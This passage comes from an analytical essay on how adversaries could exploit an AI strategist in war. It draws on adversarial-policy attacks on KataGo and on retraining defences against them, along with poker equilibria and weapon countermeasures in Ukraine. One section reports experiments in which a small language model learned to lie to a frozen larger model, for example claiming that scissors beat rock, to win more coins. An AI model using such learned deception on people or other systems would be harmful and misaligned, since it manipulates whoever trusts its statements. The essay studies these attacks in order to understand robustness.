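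These figures are lower bounds, so a better attacker might reverse the order. The researchers report that training against gradually deeper look-ahead raised the attacker's win rate to around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the same results as 90% against AlphaZero without look-ahead and 65% at its normal setting. On either reading, a system that had seemed moderately robust lost most of its games to the better-trained attacker.

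### Opponents that learn to exploit language models

An AI strategist may well rely on a language model. The closest parallel to the KataGo attack for language models is in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025), which used a bargaining game where two players repeatedly divide some coins. In each round, both players draw a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other player values each coin at 1. Each player sends a message and then says how many coins it wants. If their requests add up to more coins than there are, they share the coins in proportion to their requests.

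The researchers froze GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and trained a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, to earn as much as possible against it. After about 50 training steps, the small model began exploiting the large one. Sometimes it claimed that scissors beat rock and that GPT-OSS should therefore ask for fewer coins, and GPT-OSS accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano, which the researchers could access only through OpenAI's paid interface, had a similar result.

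Both victims ran at low reasoning effort, and today's models are far more capable, so that particular lie would probably fail now. The method could still work, because it only needs a fixed model that will play as many games as the attacker wants. But when the fixed victim was an agent that repaid cooperation and punished greed, the learner found nothing to exploit and ended up cooperating.

An opponent trained against one model may also just become a better player. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter buyer to haggle over 802 products with a fixed seller, itself a copy of the same model. The buyer's reward was the share of the bargaining range it captured:

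reward = (budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

At first the buyer opened close to its full budget. It soon learned to open very low, which led to a period of deadlock, and then it learned to argue for its price. It eventually got better deals than models more than ten times its size, and it kept this advantage against stronger sellers it hadn't met in training. But the researchers had deliberately blocked the easiest kind of exploit, which a real enemy would look for first. Their software intercepted any offer to sell below the seller's own cost, so the buyer couldn't learn to provoke such errors.

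In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained language models of several sizes as sellers and tested each in 1,152 negotiations with two leading models it had not faced in training. The largest seller, with 31 billion parameters, improved its score by 0.078, and the smallest by only 0.001. When they trained the smallest at ten times the learning rate, its overall score rose, but most of the gain came against the buyer from the same model family as its training partners. They ran each training only once, so this result is tentative. If it holds up, an enemy would gain a good deal from learning which company's model an AI strategist is built on, even without access to the strategist itself.

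The evidence from other games is thinner. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) had language models play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, and found that persuasion worked well on Mistral-Small, the only model targeted. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which studied Liar's Poker, the bids of OpenAI's o3 followed its hand so closely that the next player could infer its cards. o3 is now well out of date, but an enemy could find this kind of weakness in any predictable system by watching it.

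A language model's record depends heavily on which opponents it faces, even when none of them has trained to exploit it. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had ten models play two-player poker, with 20,000 hands for each pair. GPT-5 mini finished last by a wide margin but won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Grok 4 beat only three of its nine opponents but came third in total winnings because it won so much from the weak ones. A government that saw only Grok 4's total would have overestimated how safe a choice it was.

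These experiments show that the method used to beat KataGo can also work on language models. None of them involved a war, and none had a determined opponent train against a current leading model running at full effort.

### What an enemy state could get hold of

The researchers who beat KataGo knew the exact rules of the game, had a copy of the system, which never changed, and could practice against it as much as their budget allowed. An enemy state would have each of these advantages only in part.

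A copy of the system is the hardest to get, and espionage is the most direct route. Stolen weights would give the enemy more access than the KataGo researchers had, since the researchers only queried the network. The enemy would still need the software around the model, the format of its sensor data and the limits set by its commanders, because these help determine what the system does. More users mean more places to steal from, and the Pentagon wants millions of people to use Maven. A user's login would provide something close to the KataGo researchers' access, although someone might notice a user who asked thousands of odd questions.

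An enemy can get a partial copy of an AI strategist that was built on an open or commercial model. Anyone can download an open model. Maven has used Anthropic's Claude, and outsiders can pay to query the public versions of Claude. The enemy can't see how the military has adapted the model, and those changes could matter a lot. Different versions of the Go program KataGo had different weaknesses. Through most of its own training, the first adversary beat the latest version in more than 90% of games, but its win rate against a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training eventually fell to around 22%. An attack developed against a related public model, or against a copy stolen three years ago, might therefore fail against the system in service. A weakness shared by all the related models would be more dangerous, as the ring trap was for several Go programs.

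An enemy learns least about the system from long observation. He sees what it did in the situations that arose, but not what it would have done in others. He may not know which decisions came from the system and which came from the officers around it. The organisers of the poker contest revealed both players' cards after every hand, but he won't get the equivalent information. He can still build an imitation of the system from what he has seen and train against that. Timbers and colleagues point out that a best response to an approximate model of the opponent is weaker but can still expose real flaws. He can also provoke the system in peacetime, for example by sending a few drones towards the islands and recording which radars switch on.

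An attacker who plans against an imitation of the system has to allow for being wrong about the real one, because a failed attack can end in a heavy loss. In the losing games shown on the researchers' page *Adversarial policies in Go*, the ring trap failed and the adversary lost by between 127 and 283 points on a board with 361. A state that staked a war on such a trap could lose the war if the trap failed.

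Poker researchers limit this risk with a method called a restricted Nash response. The player assumes that the opponent will behave as the model predicts with probability p, and will otherwise do whatever hurts the player most. Suppose an enemy is 75% sure that an AI strategist will keep playing 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors. Playing paper every time would win him an average of 0.25 points a round if he is right, but could lose him a full point a round if the system has switched to scissors. The restricted response is to play paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third. This wins about 0.17 points a round on average if he is right and never loses more than about 0.33 on average, so he keeps two-thirds of the gain with a third of the risk. An enemy who can only observe the system could sensibly fight this way. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that learns from past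 hands to exploit weak opponents, so software can do some of the observing.

An enemy with a copy or an imitation of the system can easily practise against it, but he needs a simulation of war to practise in. His simulation has the same gaps as the owner's, and a trick that works in it may only exploit a fault in the simulator. This is probably the best reason to expect exploitation to be harder in war than in Go. Smaller tricks avoid much of this problem. An enemy who wants to know whether a decoy fools the system's target recognition can build the decoy and photograph it from the air. He also needs far less reliability than the researchers achieved over hundreds of games, because he might need to surprise the system only once, in the opening week.

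The enemy also benefits from studying a system that doesn't change, and this is the only one of his advantages that the owner fully controls. Retraining the system or changing its settings can make the enemy's preparation obsolete, and officers who sometimes overrule it make it harder to predict. KataGo's developers retrained it against the ring trap, with mixed success. But retraining also makes past results weaker evidence of how the system will perform, so a government that wants to rely on 50 wargames and two campaigns has a reason to leave its AI strategist unchanged. That gives the enemy more time to practise against the system he will meet.

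## How far a system can be hardened against opponents it has not met

KataGo's developers began retraining it against the ring trap in December 2022. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested how well this had worked and tried two further defences. They trained an attacker that beat each of the defended programs, though the attacks took more computing than before. Go ought to be an easy case, because the program is so strong, its opponent has few options, and people can easily teach a novice to avoid the ring trap.

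### Training on known attacks

Adversarial training means adding examples of attacks to what a system learns from. KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions in which the trap was already under way. Two copies of KataGo played on from there, so the program met rings far more often than in ordinary self-play. The original attacker, which had won 97% of its games against the 2022 version, won none against the retrained version.

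Tseng and colleagues then let the attacker resume training against the defended program. The attacker's win rate climbed from zero to 92%, using 8% of the computing that had gone into the defence, and its new trap was only a slight variant of the old one. A second attacker, started from an early copy that hadn't yet learned the ring trap, found an unrelated trick. It led KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier board positions prevented KataGo from recapturing.

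In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the training data. By May, the ring attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, and the gift trick's win rate had fallen from 91% to zero when it examined 512. The researchers then trained another ring attacker, starting from an older one and using a further 293 chip-days. It won 75% of its games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

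The lesson seems not to carry over because rings come in a huge number of forms, differing in size, in the shape of the stones inside and in how many empty points each group has left. According to Tseng and colleagues, these differences hardly matter to a human, who can capture the stones inside before losing the ring. KataGo appears to learn the answer for the rings it has practised on without learning that principle.

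### Nine rounds of attack and defence

If one round of training fixes one weakness, many rounds might fix most of them. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained the defender until it stopped improving against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved defender, and did this nine times. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself to preserve its general skill.

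Each new defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had practised on, and it also beat the attackers from earlier rounds. The researchers then trained a fresh attacker that had never seen the intermediate versions. It used less than 5% of the computing that had gone into the final defender and won 81% of its games against that defender. The defender examined 512 positions per move, and KataGo already plays at a superhuman level with 64.

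| Defending program | Attacker | Attacker's win rate at 512 positions per move | At 4,096 | At 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attacker | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, May 2024 | New ring attacker | – | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | – | 59% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 81% | 4% | – |

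Deeper search helped the hardened programs a good deal. The fresh attacker won almost no games when they searched 4,096 positions, whereas the original attack on the 2022 version still worked most of the time at 10 million. But the ninth-round attacker, which had trained for longer, won 42% of its games even at 65,536. An owner who tested only against the fresh attacker would have wrongly concluded that deeper search had solved the problem.

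Hardening also made the program worse at ordinary Go. After nine rounds of hardening, it lost 66% of its games against the 2022 version it started from, with both sides examining 4,096 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues had accepted in advance that it would lose some strength. A comparison based on head-to-head results would again favour the 2022 version, although it was easier to trap.

Across the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them, so methods that find weaknesses with less computing would allow many more rounds. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which searches directly for a varied set of situations that a system handles badly, without training an opponent.

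### Changing the network

KataGo's network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, while a ring can stretch across most of the board. To test whether this caused the weakness, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that used a transformer, a type of network that can relate any two points directly. By their estimate it reached the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original ring attacker won 2.5% of games against it without ever having played it before. After further training, the attacker won 78%, even with the transformer examining 65,536 positions per move. This attacker had used over four times as much computing as the transformer, most of it earlier, against KataGo, so the result is weak evidence of how much computing it would take to attack such a program from scratch. It does suggest that the type of network wasn't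 the main cause, and the researchers suspect self-play instead.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, by Ju, Wu and colleagues, reports more success from mixing the two types of network. In positions from 24 of the original attacker's games, the mixed network cut the attack's chance of success from 70% to 24%. But this was a fixed, old attack, and KataGo's defence had passed that kind of test perfectly before a retrained attacker beat it.

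KataGo began moving to transformers in the summer of 2026. The training site run by KataGo's developers describes them as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier networks, but cautions that its ratings may be slightly inflated because the networks are rated only on games against other KataGo networks. Such ratings can show that the new networks are better at Go, but testing whether they are harder to trap requires a newly trained attacker.

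Even without a trap, an opponent can beat a system with a strong record by changing his approach. Two Chinese match reports, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) and 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), cover three games that KataGo played in July against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. Shin had a head start of two stones, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. KataGo had beaten other professionals overwhelmingly at that handicap, and it won the first game easily. Shin found a better plan after that one defeat. He settled much of the board early, avoided fights to protect his lead, and won the next two games, though three games with a head start don't prove much.

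### A league of exploiters

If self-play is to blame, the natural remedy is to train against opponents that play differently. The best-known attempt is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a video game in which players build bases and armies and see only part of the map. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) describes its training.

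DeepMind trained AlphaStar in a league designed to make its "main agents" strong. "Main exploiters" trained only to beat the current main agents, even with strategies that would fail against anyone else, and "league exploiters" trained to find weaknesses that the whole league shared. The league also kept frozen copies of past players, so a main agent that forgot how to beat an old strategy would lose to the copies that used it.

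The main agents played most often against the opponents they found hardest. One rule gave each opponent a weight of (1 − w)², where w is the main agent's chance of beating that opponent. An opponent the agent beat half the time got a weight of 0.25, and one it beat 90% of the time got 0.01, so the agent played the harder opponent 25 times as often.

The finished program ranked above 99.8% of rated human players, but it played them anonymously, so they had no chance to study it. In the winter of 2018–19, several versions of an earlier AlphaStar, also trained in a league, had beaten two professionals by a combined 10–0. One of them, Grzegorz Komincz, could draw on those games when he played a new version in a live match, which he won. He kept flying a few units into its base and pulling them out when its army came home to defend, which stopped it from attacking. His preparation may not have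 been the only reason he won, because the new version had trained for less time and had a more restricted view of the map.

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, used two simple simulated games to test whether practising against a varied population of opponents protects a defender from new attackers. The attackers had to train for longer to beat a defender that had practised this way, and larger populations gave more protection, but successful attacks were still possible.

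A league can prepare a system only for the strategies its exploiters find, in the conditions where they search. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* also describes MAESTRO, a method that varies the opponent and the surroundings together, since an opponent may be dangerous only in certain places. The owners of the invented AI strategist would want exploiters that fight among islands, because the best way to beat it there may not work in the desert.

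### Why poker has a near-perfect defence

Game theory offers a way to harden a system without finding its attackers one by one. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability, so an opponent gains nothing by studying it. *Heads-up limit hold'em poker is solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) presents a strategy extremely close to equilibrium for the two-player form of poker mentioned earlier. Even the best possible counter-strategy gains less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory opening bets) per hand, which is too little for a person to reliably tell the strategy from perfect play in a lifetime of games.

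They used a fast variant of counterfactual regret minimisation, in which the program plays against itself. For each action at each decision, it keeps a running total, called the action's regret, of how much better it would have done by always choosing that action there. The next time it faces that decision, it chooses among the actions with positive regret in proportion to their totals. If the totals are 6 for raising, 2 for calling and −3 for folding, it raises 75% of the time and calls 25%. In two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, the average of all the strategies it has used approaches an equilibrium.

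Unlike KataGo in its self-play, Bowling and colleagues' program worked through every decision in the game, including those that no sensible opponent would bring about. This left no unexamined positions that an opponent could exploit with something like the ring trap. The calculation used 4,800 processor cores for more than two months.

War lacks most of what made this possible:

| Heads-up limit hold'em | War |
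|---|---|
| The rules list every legal action. | Either side may use a weapon or tactic that the other has never considered. |
| A computer can work through every decision. | Nobody can even list the decisions. |
| There are two players. | Allies, neutral states and armed groups also make choices. |
| One player's gain is the other's loss. | Both sides may gain from a ceasefire, and both lose from nuclear escalation. |
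| Chips measure the result exactly. | Governments disagree about what a result is worth, and change their minds. |
| Luck evens out over many hands. | A state may fight one decisive campaign. |

The size of the game is the obstacle most likely to become easier to overcome. Tseng and colleagues point to a program that approximated equilibrium play in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a tree of possible games 10^175 times larger than Go's. More computing won't remove the other obstacles. When the players' interests partly coincide, even a perfect equilibrium strategy loses its guarantee. Two convoys meeting on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or if both keep right, so a driver who has worked out both equilibria still has to guess which one the other driver expects.

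A military could still compute an equilibrium strategy for a simplified model of war, such as a model of choosing where to patrol or which of several routes to defend. No enemy could exploit that strategy within the model, but an enemy who did something the model left out might.

### How a better record can hide a weaker system

Equilibrium play also has a price: like the even-handed policy in rock-paper-scissors, it passes up chances to punish a weak enemy's habits. Suppose an AI strategist must send its reserve north or south before an attack. If it guesses right it wins 90% of the time, and if it guesses wrong it wins 30%. Sending the reserve each way half the time wins 60%, whatever the enemy does. But past enemies attacked in the north 80% of the time, so the system can win more often by favouring the north:

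| How often the reserve goes north | Win rate against past enemies | Win rate against an enemy who has studied it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 75% | 69% | 45% |
| 100% | 78% | 30% |

Over 50 wargames against the usual enemies, the system that always goes north would win about 39 and the balanced system about 30. A government that chose by these results would buy the one that is easier to exploit.

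Exploiting weak enemies can be sensible, since extra wins may shorten a war and save lives. Whether it is the better choice depends on r, the chance that the next enemy has worked out that the system always goes north. Always going north wins 0.78 × (1 − r) + 0.30 × r on average, which falls below 60% once r exceeds 37.5%. In the invented case, where the enemy has had four years to study the system, the balanced policy looks better. Analysts can't get r from the system's record, because it depends on what the next enemy has learned.

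### Stationing forces while the enemy watches

In *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty*, Norris, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to build an enemy's reaction into military planning. Their program selects where to station forces before a war starts. In the main simulation, it assigns 20 assets, such as aircraft, munitions and repair crews, to five American bases between Hawaii and the Indian Ocean.

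The ordinary version of the program works from a list of attack scenarios, each with a probability. It discounts each base's strategic value by the average threat there and fills the best bases first. The modelled enemy may then see where the forces are and shift the probabilities:

new probability = (1 − λ) × old probability + λ × share of exposure

Here λ is the chance that the enemy sees the placement. A scenario's exposure is the sum, over all bases, of the number of assets at each base times the threat to that base. The share is this exposure divided by the total for all scenarios. The robust version of the program places forces and then lets the enemy react, repeating both steps until the placement stops changing or ten rounds have passed.

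The robust version did best when the original probabilities were misleading. In that test, the planner put a 95% chance on no attack and 5% on a devastating attack on the most valuable base, Kadena in Okinawa. The ordinary version put all the forces at Kadena. Even a 25% chance that the enemy would see this placement raised the probability of the attack from 5% to about 29%. If the enemy was sure to see it, the ordinary version's score, which combines readiness, the spread of forces and upkeep, fell by 64%. The robust version moved the forces to the next-best base and scored 158% more than the ordinary version.

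With two other sets of probabilities, the robust version did much worse than the ordinary one when the enemy was sure to see the placement, losing 58% and 60% of its score. Both losses are larger in absolute terms than the gain in the misleading case, though Norris and colleagues describe them as small. They attribute the losses to a procedure that can cycle without settling when the enemy reacts sharply, and they suggest ranking bases by their worst scenario instead. In a separate test on 50 harsher scenarios that the programs hadn't used for planning, that simpler rule had the best worst-case readiness in both the Pacific and Europe, while the robust version came slightly behind simple averaging.

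Planning for the harshest threats improved worst-case readiness by 18%, but the forces went to bases worth 10.7% less on average.

All of these results come from simulation, where the enemy can make attacks on the planner's list more or less likely but can't invent new ones. The method could help a planner prepare for an enemy who responds cleverly using known options, but it offers little protection against a plan that nobody on the planner's side has thought of.

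### Updating the system during a war

An owner can also wait for the enemy to reveal a trick and then retrain the system. The KataGo results suggest that this works well against a trick that stays the same, and that learning to resist a known attack takes much less effort than finding a new one. Tseng and colleagues suggest going further by updating the defender while the attacker is still learning, but they didn't test this. In practice, an update's value depends on whether it arrives before the enemy moves on to another trick.

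In war, the military staff using the system would also have to recognise the trick. KataGo's developers had complete records of its defeats and could generate as many similar games as they liked. A staff that has lost one battle may not know whether the system was tricked or unlucky. If the staff suspects a trick, it needs a simulator that can reproduce what happened.

Retraining the system on data from the fighting also gives the enemy some control over what it learns. They could send harmless drones along one route every night until the system shifts its air defences towards that route, or away from it, and then plan the real attack around that change. Engineers would need to check new data for such patterns before using it, which takes time.

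Each update also means that earlier wins are evidence about an older policy. If engineers retrained the invented system after the fortieth of its 50 wins, counting only the ten wins by the current version would raise the 95% upper bound on its chance of losing another such game from about 6% to about 26%. The right bound is probably somewhere between the two, since a small update may leave most decisions unchanged. But updates can have large side effects. The Go program that went through nine rounds of hardening began as a copy of KataGo, and afterward it lost to KataGo in about two-thirds of their games.

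The owner can check whether the wargame part of the record still applies by running the new version through the old games. If it makes the same choices in nearly all of them, the earlier wins are still some evidence about it. The owner has to keep some of those games out of the retraining, or the test will partly measure memorization. Nobody can rerun the two real campaigns, so they become weaker evidence about the system in service with each update.

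KataGo's developers rate each version separately, and their site lists 958 networks since 2020 and more than two million rating games. A military could do the same with automated wargames, but it would also need to train a new attacker against each version, because ratings don't show which weaknesses an attacker could learn to exploit. Training the attacker that beat the nine-round program took about 1,400 days of computing on a single V100 chip. Repeating that test every week for a system updated weekly would take about 200 such chips running all the time. A state could easily afford that if its simulation of war ran as fast as a game of Go.

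## How quickly enemies erode an advantage in war

How often an AI strategist needs updating depends on how long its methods keep working once an enemy has seen them. The best measurements of how fast a determined enemy adapts come from weapons in Ukraine, but they don't show that an AI strategist would fail.

### Luttwak on the cost of winning

Edward Luttwak, a military strategist who has advised the Pentagon, argues that success in war provokes the reactions that undo it. In *Strategy*, a talk about his book, Luttwak (2002) says that a company with a good product can usually do better by selling more of it, but an army that keeps repeating a winning formula will "unfailingly" reach a culminating point, and collapse if it continues, because "your very victory evokes reactions".

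Some of these reactions are political, as when neutral countries begin to fear the winner and the defeated find new allies. Others are tactical. Luttwak imagines an anti-tank weapon that no countermeasure can defeat. Opponents would give up tanks, leaving the weapon without targets. *The Logic of War and Peace*, a Defense.info review of the book, describes his similar view of technology, in which a new weapon gives a short advantage, the enemy counters it, and someone then has to overcome that countermeasure.

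One could infer from Luttwak's argument that the most used method loses its effectiveness fastest, because each use shows the enemy how the method works and each success gives him another reason to develop a counter. This inference doesn't account for how hard each method is to counter.

"Unfailingly" is also too strong, since a war can end before the reaction arrives. The theory is difficult to test because it can explain a conqueror's collapse by saying he went past the culminating point, and his success by saying he stopped in time. Luttwak's main examples are Napoleon, Hitler and Attila, who all failed. Still, he gives a good reason to expect that a winning record will itself change what enemies do, and the war in Ukraine gives some idea of how long that takes.

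### Guided shells in Ukraine

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that uses GPS to steer itself to a target. Russian forces countered it with jammers that send signals up from the ground in a cone. A shell that flies through the cone may go off course.

In *Too Critical to Fail*, a statement to a House subcommittee, Patt (2024) put the shell's success rate at 70% when Ukraine first used it and 6% six weeks later. That drop raised the number of shells needed for each hit from about 1.4 to about 17.

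Confidential Ukrainian assessments obtained by The Washington Post describe a similar collapse over a longer period. More than half of the shells hit their targets in early 2023, but fewer than a tenth did several months later. The analysts counted hits that observers saw. They warned that gunners fired far fewer shells towards the end and that many of those went unobserved, so the final rate is uncertain.

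Both accounts describe a fall of the same size, but they differ on how fast it happened. Daniel Patt, a researcher at the Hudson Institute, credits his figures in a footnote to Jack Watling, who studies land warfare at the British institute RUSI. The footnote gives no dates, number of shells or definition of success. Patt may be counting from an earlier date than the Ukrainian analysts, or describing one part of the front where jamming arrived quickly. Neither account explains the difference. It matters because a fix that took three months would have come much too late on Patt's timing but might have been useful on the Ukrainian analysts' timing.

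The Ukrainian assessments also cover JDAMs, guided bombs that aircraft drop. Ukraine introduced them in February 2023. Within weeks, jamming had reduced their success rate, and some landed three-quarters of a mile off target. The United States and the manufacturers supplied guidance that better resisted jamming in May. Russia stepped up its countermeasures over the summer, and the hit rate was lowest in July. Even so, more than 60% of the bombs hit for much of the year, so a countered weapon may still be worth using.

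Some weapons held up better. Nearly 90% of GBU-39s, which are small bombs that are harder to detect and intercept, struck their targets. But Ukraine first received them in November 2023 and its analysts finished writing in April 2024, so Russia had less than six months to respond. Ukrainian officials expected the weapons that were still working to become much less effective within a year.

In these cases, a method's dependence on something the enemy can attack seems to matter at least as much as how often the enemy sees it. Gunners fire far more ordinary shells than Excalibur shells, but ordinary shells don't depend on a satellite signal. Ukraine's command asked its allies for old, unguided cluster rockets for the same reason.

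None of these weapons made strategic choices, but their decline would undermine an AI strategist's plans if those plans relied on earlier success rates. If a system had learned that 100 hits take about 143 Excalibur shells, firing that many at a 6% success rate would produce about nine hits.

### Jet drones in 2026

By the spring of 2026, Ukraine was getting the better of Russia's propeller-driven Shahed attack drones. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026), in *A war of drones*, credit small interceptor drones, which Ukraine had proved in combat the year before and was now using in large numbers. In one week of May, Russia launched 2,500 drones, and Ukraine shot down a high proportion of them. Russian activity then fell noticeably.

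Russia responded with a faster, jet-powered drone. It launched about 350 of them in June and 1,500 in July, and the share of all drones that Ukraine intercepted began to fall. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*, explains that the jet drones threatened the cheap layer of defence that makes the system affordable, though they didn't defeat Ukraine's missile defences.

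Ukrainian officials have since reported a recovery in the share of Russia's jet-powered drones shot down. The latest figure is 80%, from the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi. *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026) reports it along with President Zelensky's figure for September. The other reported figures are a record 84% (NV, *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones*, 2026) and 77% over one week (Vivdych, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, 2026).

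| Period in 2026 | Jet drones launched | Share stopped | Official source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 2,730 | about 55% | Zelensky |
| 30 September only | – | 84% | Air Force |
| One week in late November | about 1,100 | 77% | General Staff |
| Early December | – | at least 80% | Drapatyi |

The 84% rate shows how far a single day can differ from the month as a whole. Definitions also vary, as the Air Force's figure includes drones it jammed as well as those it shot down. None of these officials gave a rate for jet drones in the summer, so it isn't clear how far the interception rate fell before it recovered.

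The rise in the interception rate also overstates Ukraine's recovery. In September, Russia launched about 640 jet drones a week, and Ukraine failed to stop about 290 of them. In the late November week, Ukraine failed to shoot down 255. The interception rate had risen by 22 points, but the number of drones getting through had fallen by only about 11% because Russia was launching so many more. According to the United Nations, the civilian death toll in October was 95% higher than a year earlier, although ballistic missiles also contributed.

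Drapatyi said that Ukraine now stops 95% or more of the older drones. After six months, Ukraine still had only an incomplete answer to the jet drones. *Jet drones made up 52 of 77 in Russia's overnight wave* (Vivdych, 2026) reported on 2 December that Ukraine had stopped a smaller share of jets than of other drones for the third night running. Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027, according to documents Zelensky described in an address (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*).

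### Millennium Challenge 2002

An AI strategist would produce a way of fighting rather than a weapon. In Millennium Challenge, an American exercise in the summer of 2002, an opponent countered a way of fighting. The exercise cost $250 million and combined live manoeuvres with computer simulations. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* gives the exercise's purpose as assessing a concept called Rapid Decisive Operations. Under this concept, commanders were supposed to know the enemy well enough to predict his reactions and win quickly.

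*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) draws on interviews with most of the senior officials involved in a war game set in 2007. The Blue team played the United States, and the Red team, led by the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, played a hostile Gulf state. Blue began with an ultimatum demanding surrender. Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming and struck first, with missiles from land, merchant ships and low-flying aircraft, and with speedboats full of explosives. He overwhelmed the fleet's defences and sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier. He recalled that this took five or ten minutes.

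Van Riper had built his plan around well-known American strengths. His account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), explains that Red sent its most sensitive orders by courier and cleared aircraft for take-off with flashing lights, because Blue could intercept electronic messages. Blue had warnings. One of its assessments noted that Red was training for simultaneous strikes on an important American unit. The day before the attack, Red rehearsed with about two-thirds of the aircraft it planned to use, and Blue didn't react. According to Zenko, Joint Forces Command's final report attributed the surprise largely to Blue's reliance on familiar, practised tactics.

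The head of the command, General Buck Kernan, had the controllers refloat the ships because real paratroopers and marines were waiting to practise a landing and the transport planes were available for only 36 hours. The controllers then forbade Red to fire on the aircraft carrying troops, made it leave air defences where Blue could destroy them, and refused to let it use chemical weapons. When Blue couldn't assemble enough force to take four disputed islands, the controllers told Red to script a surrender on two. By then Van Riper had stepped down as Red's commander, after the controllers began sending orders directly to his chief of staff.

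People still dispute whether the first attack was a fair test. At a press briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), Kernan said that the simulation had placed the fleet close to shore because the live ships had to stay in permitted lanes. The Navy would normally have fought from beyond the horizon. Engineers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences because they kept firing on civilian traffic. Both objections are serious, but Van Riper's report includes a partial answer to the second. Blue's missiles had been unable to shoot down air-launched missiles in the simulation, so a retired naval officer rescored the attack without any hits from air-launched missiles. He found that Blue would have lost only one ship fewer. The rescoring doesn't account for the fleet's position or for attacks from land and sea.

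Kernan also denied that his command had fixed the outcome. He called the event an experiment in which certain things had to happen, though beforehand he had promised "free play" in which Red could win. The command later conceded in its final report, quoted by Zenko, that it had constrained Red "to the point where the end state was scripted".

One game from an unrealistic starting position is weak evidence of how often such a fleet would lose, but it does show why a record of wins can be unreliable. Anyone who added Blue's final victory to the concept's list of wins would be counting a result that the controllers had arranged. In a similar case the year before, controllers told Van Riper that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue's commander never knew where they were. Joint Forces Command then told Congress that the exercise supported its ideas.

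### A simple model of the race

Suppose an AI strategist's method works until the enemy fields a counter, which takes him Tc weeks. The owner then needs Tu weeks to field an answer, and the cycle starts again. The owner is ahead for this share of the time:

share of time ahead = Tc / (Tc + Tu)

The model is only an illustration, and the numbers below are invented.

| Enemy's weeks to counter (Tc) | Owner's weeks to answer (Tu) | Share of time the owner is ahead |
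|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 33% |
| 6 | 6 | 50% |
| 6 | 1 | 86% |
| 2 | 12 | 14% |

The shares depend only on the ratio of the two times. If both sides become ten times faster, the cycles get shorter but the shares stay the same.

The JDAM case roughly fits this model, with a drop within weeks, a fix in May and a new low in July. But the bombs mostly kept hitting, so "ahead" and "behind" oversimplify what happened. In the model, each side also waits for the other to move. But Russia launched hundreds of jet drones within weeks of the interceptors' success in May, so it must have started developing them much earlier.

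The model also treats all weeks as equally valuable, although the first few may decide a war. In the invented case, the enemy has had four years to study the system and could begin the war with a counter ready, which would put the owner behind from the first day. If answering that counter took 12 weeks and the war lasted 10, the owner would never catch up.

### The case that AI will out-adapt its enemies

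People ran both sides of all these contests. A superhuman AI strategist might do far better. Before using a method, it could work out the enemy's best counter and prepare an answer. If it had answers ready for half of the counters it met, the average Tu in the first row of the table would fall from 12 weeks to six, and the owner would be ahead half the time. With answers ready for three-quarters of them, the owner would be ahead two-thirds of the time. Human foresight leaves room for improvement. Harasym and colleagues fault Ukraine's leaders for failing to anticipate the jets, though a faster drone was not an unusual idea, and Blue's staff in 2002 had a written warning.

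The system could also vary its methods, so that the enemy saw less of each and had no fixed policy to practise against. If that lengthened Tc from six weeks to 18, with Tu still at 12, the owner would be ahead 60% of the time.

An AI strategist might also notice sooner when a method stops working. If a shell normally hits 70% of the time, the chance that two or fewer of the next ten will hit is about one in 600, so a system that read every battlefield report could flag such a drop within days. Ukraine's command began writing its assessments in the autumn of 2023, after most of Excalibur's decline. Some responses need no new equipment. Ukrainian forces have sent drones to destroy known jammers before firing guided rockets, and this sometimes worked. An AI strategist that knew where every unit was could order such an attack the same day.

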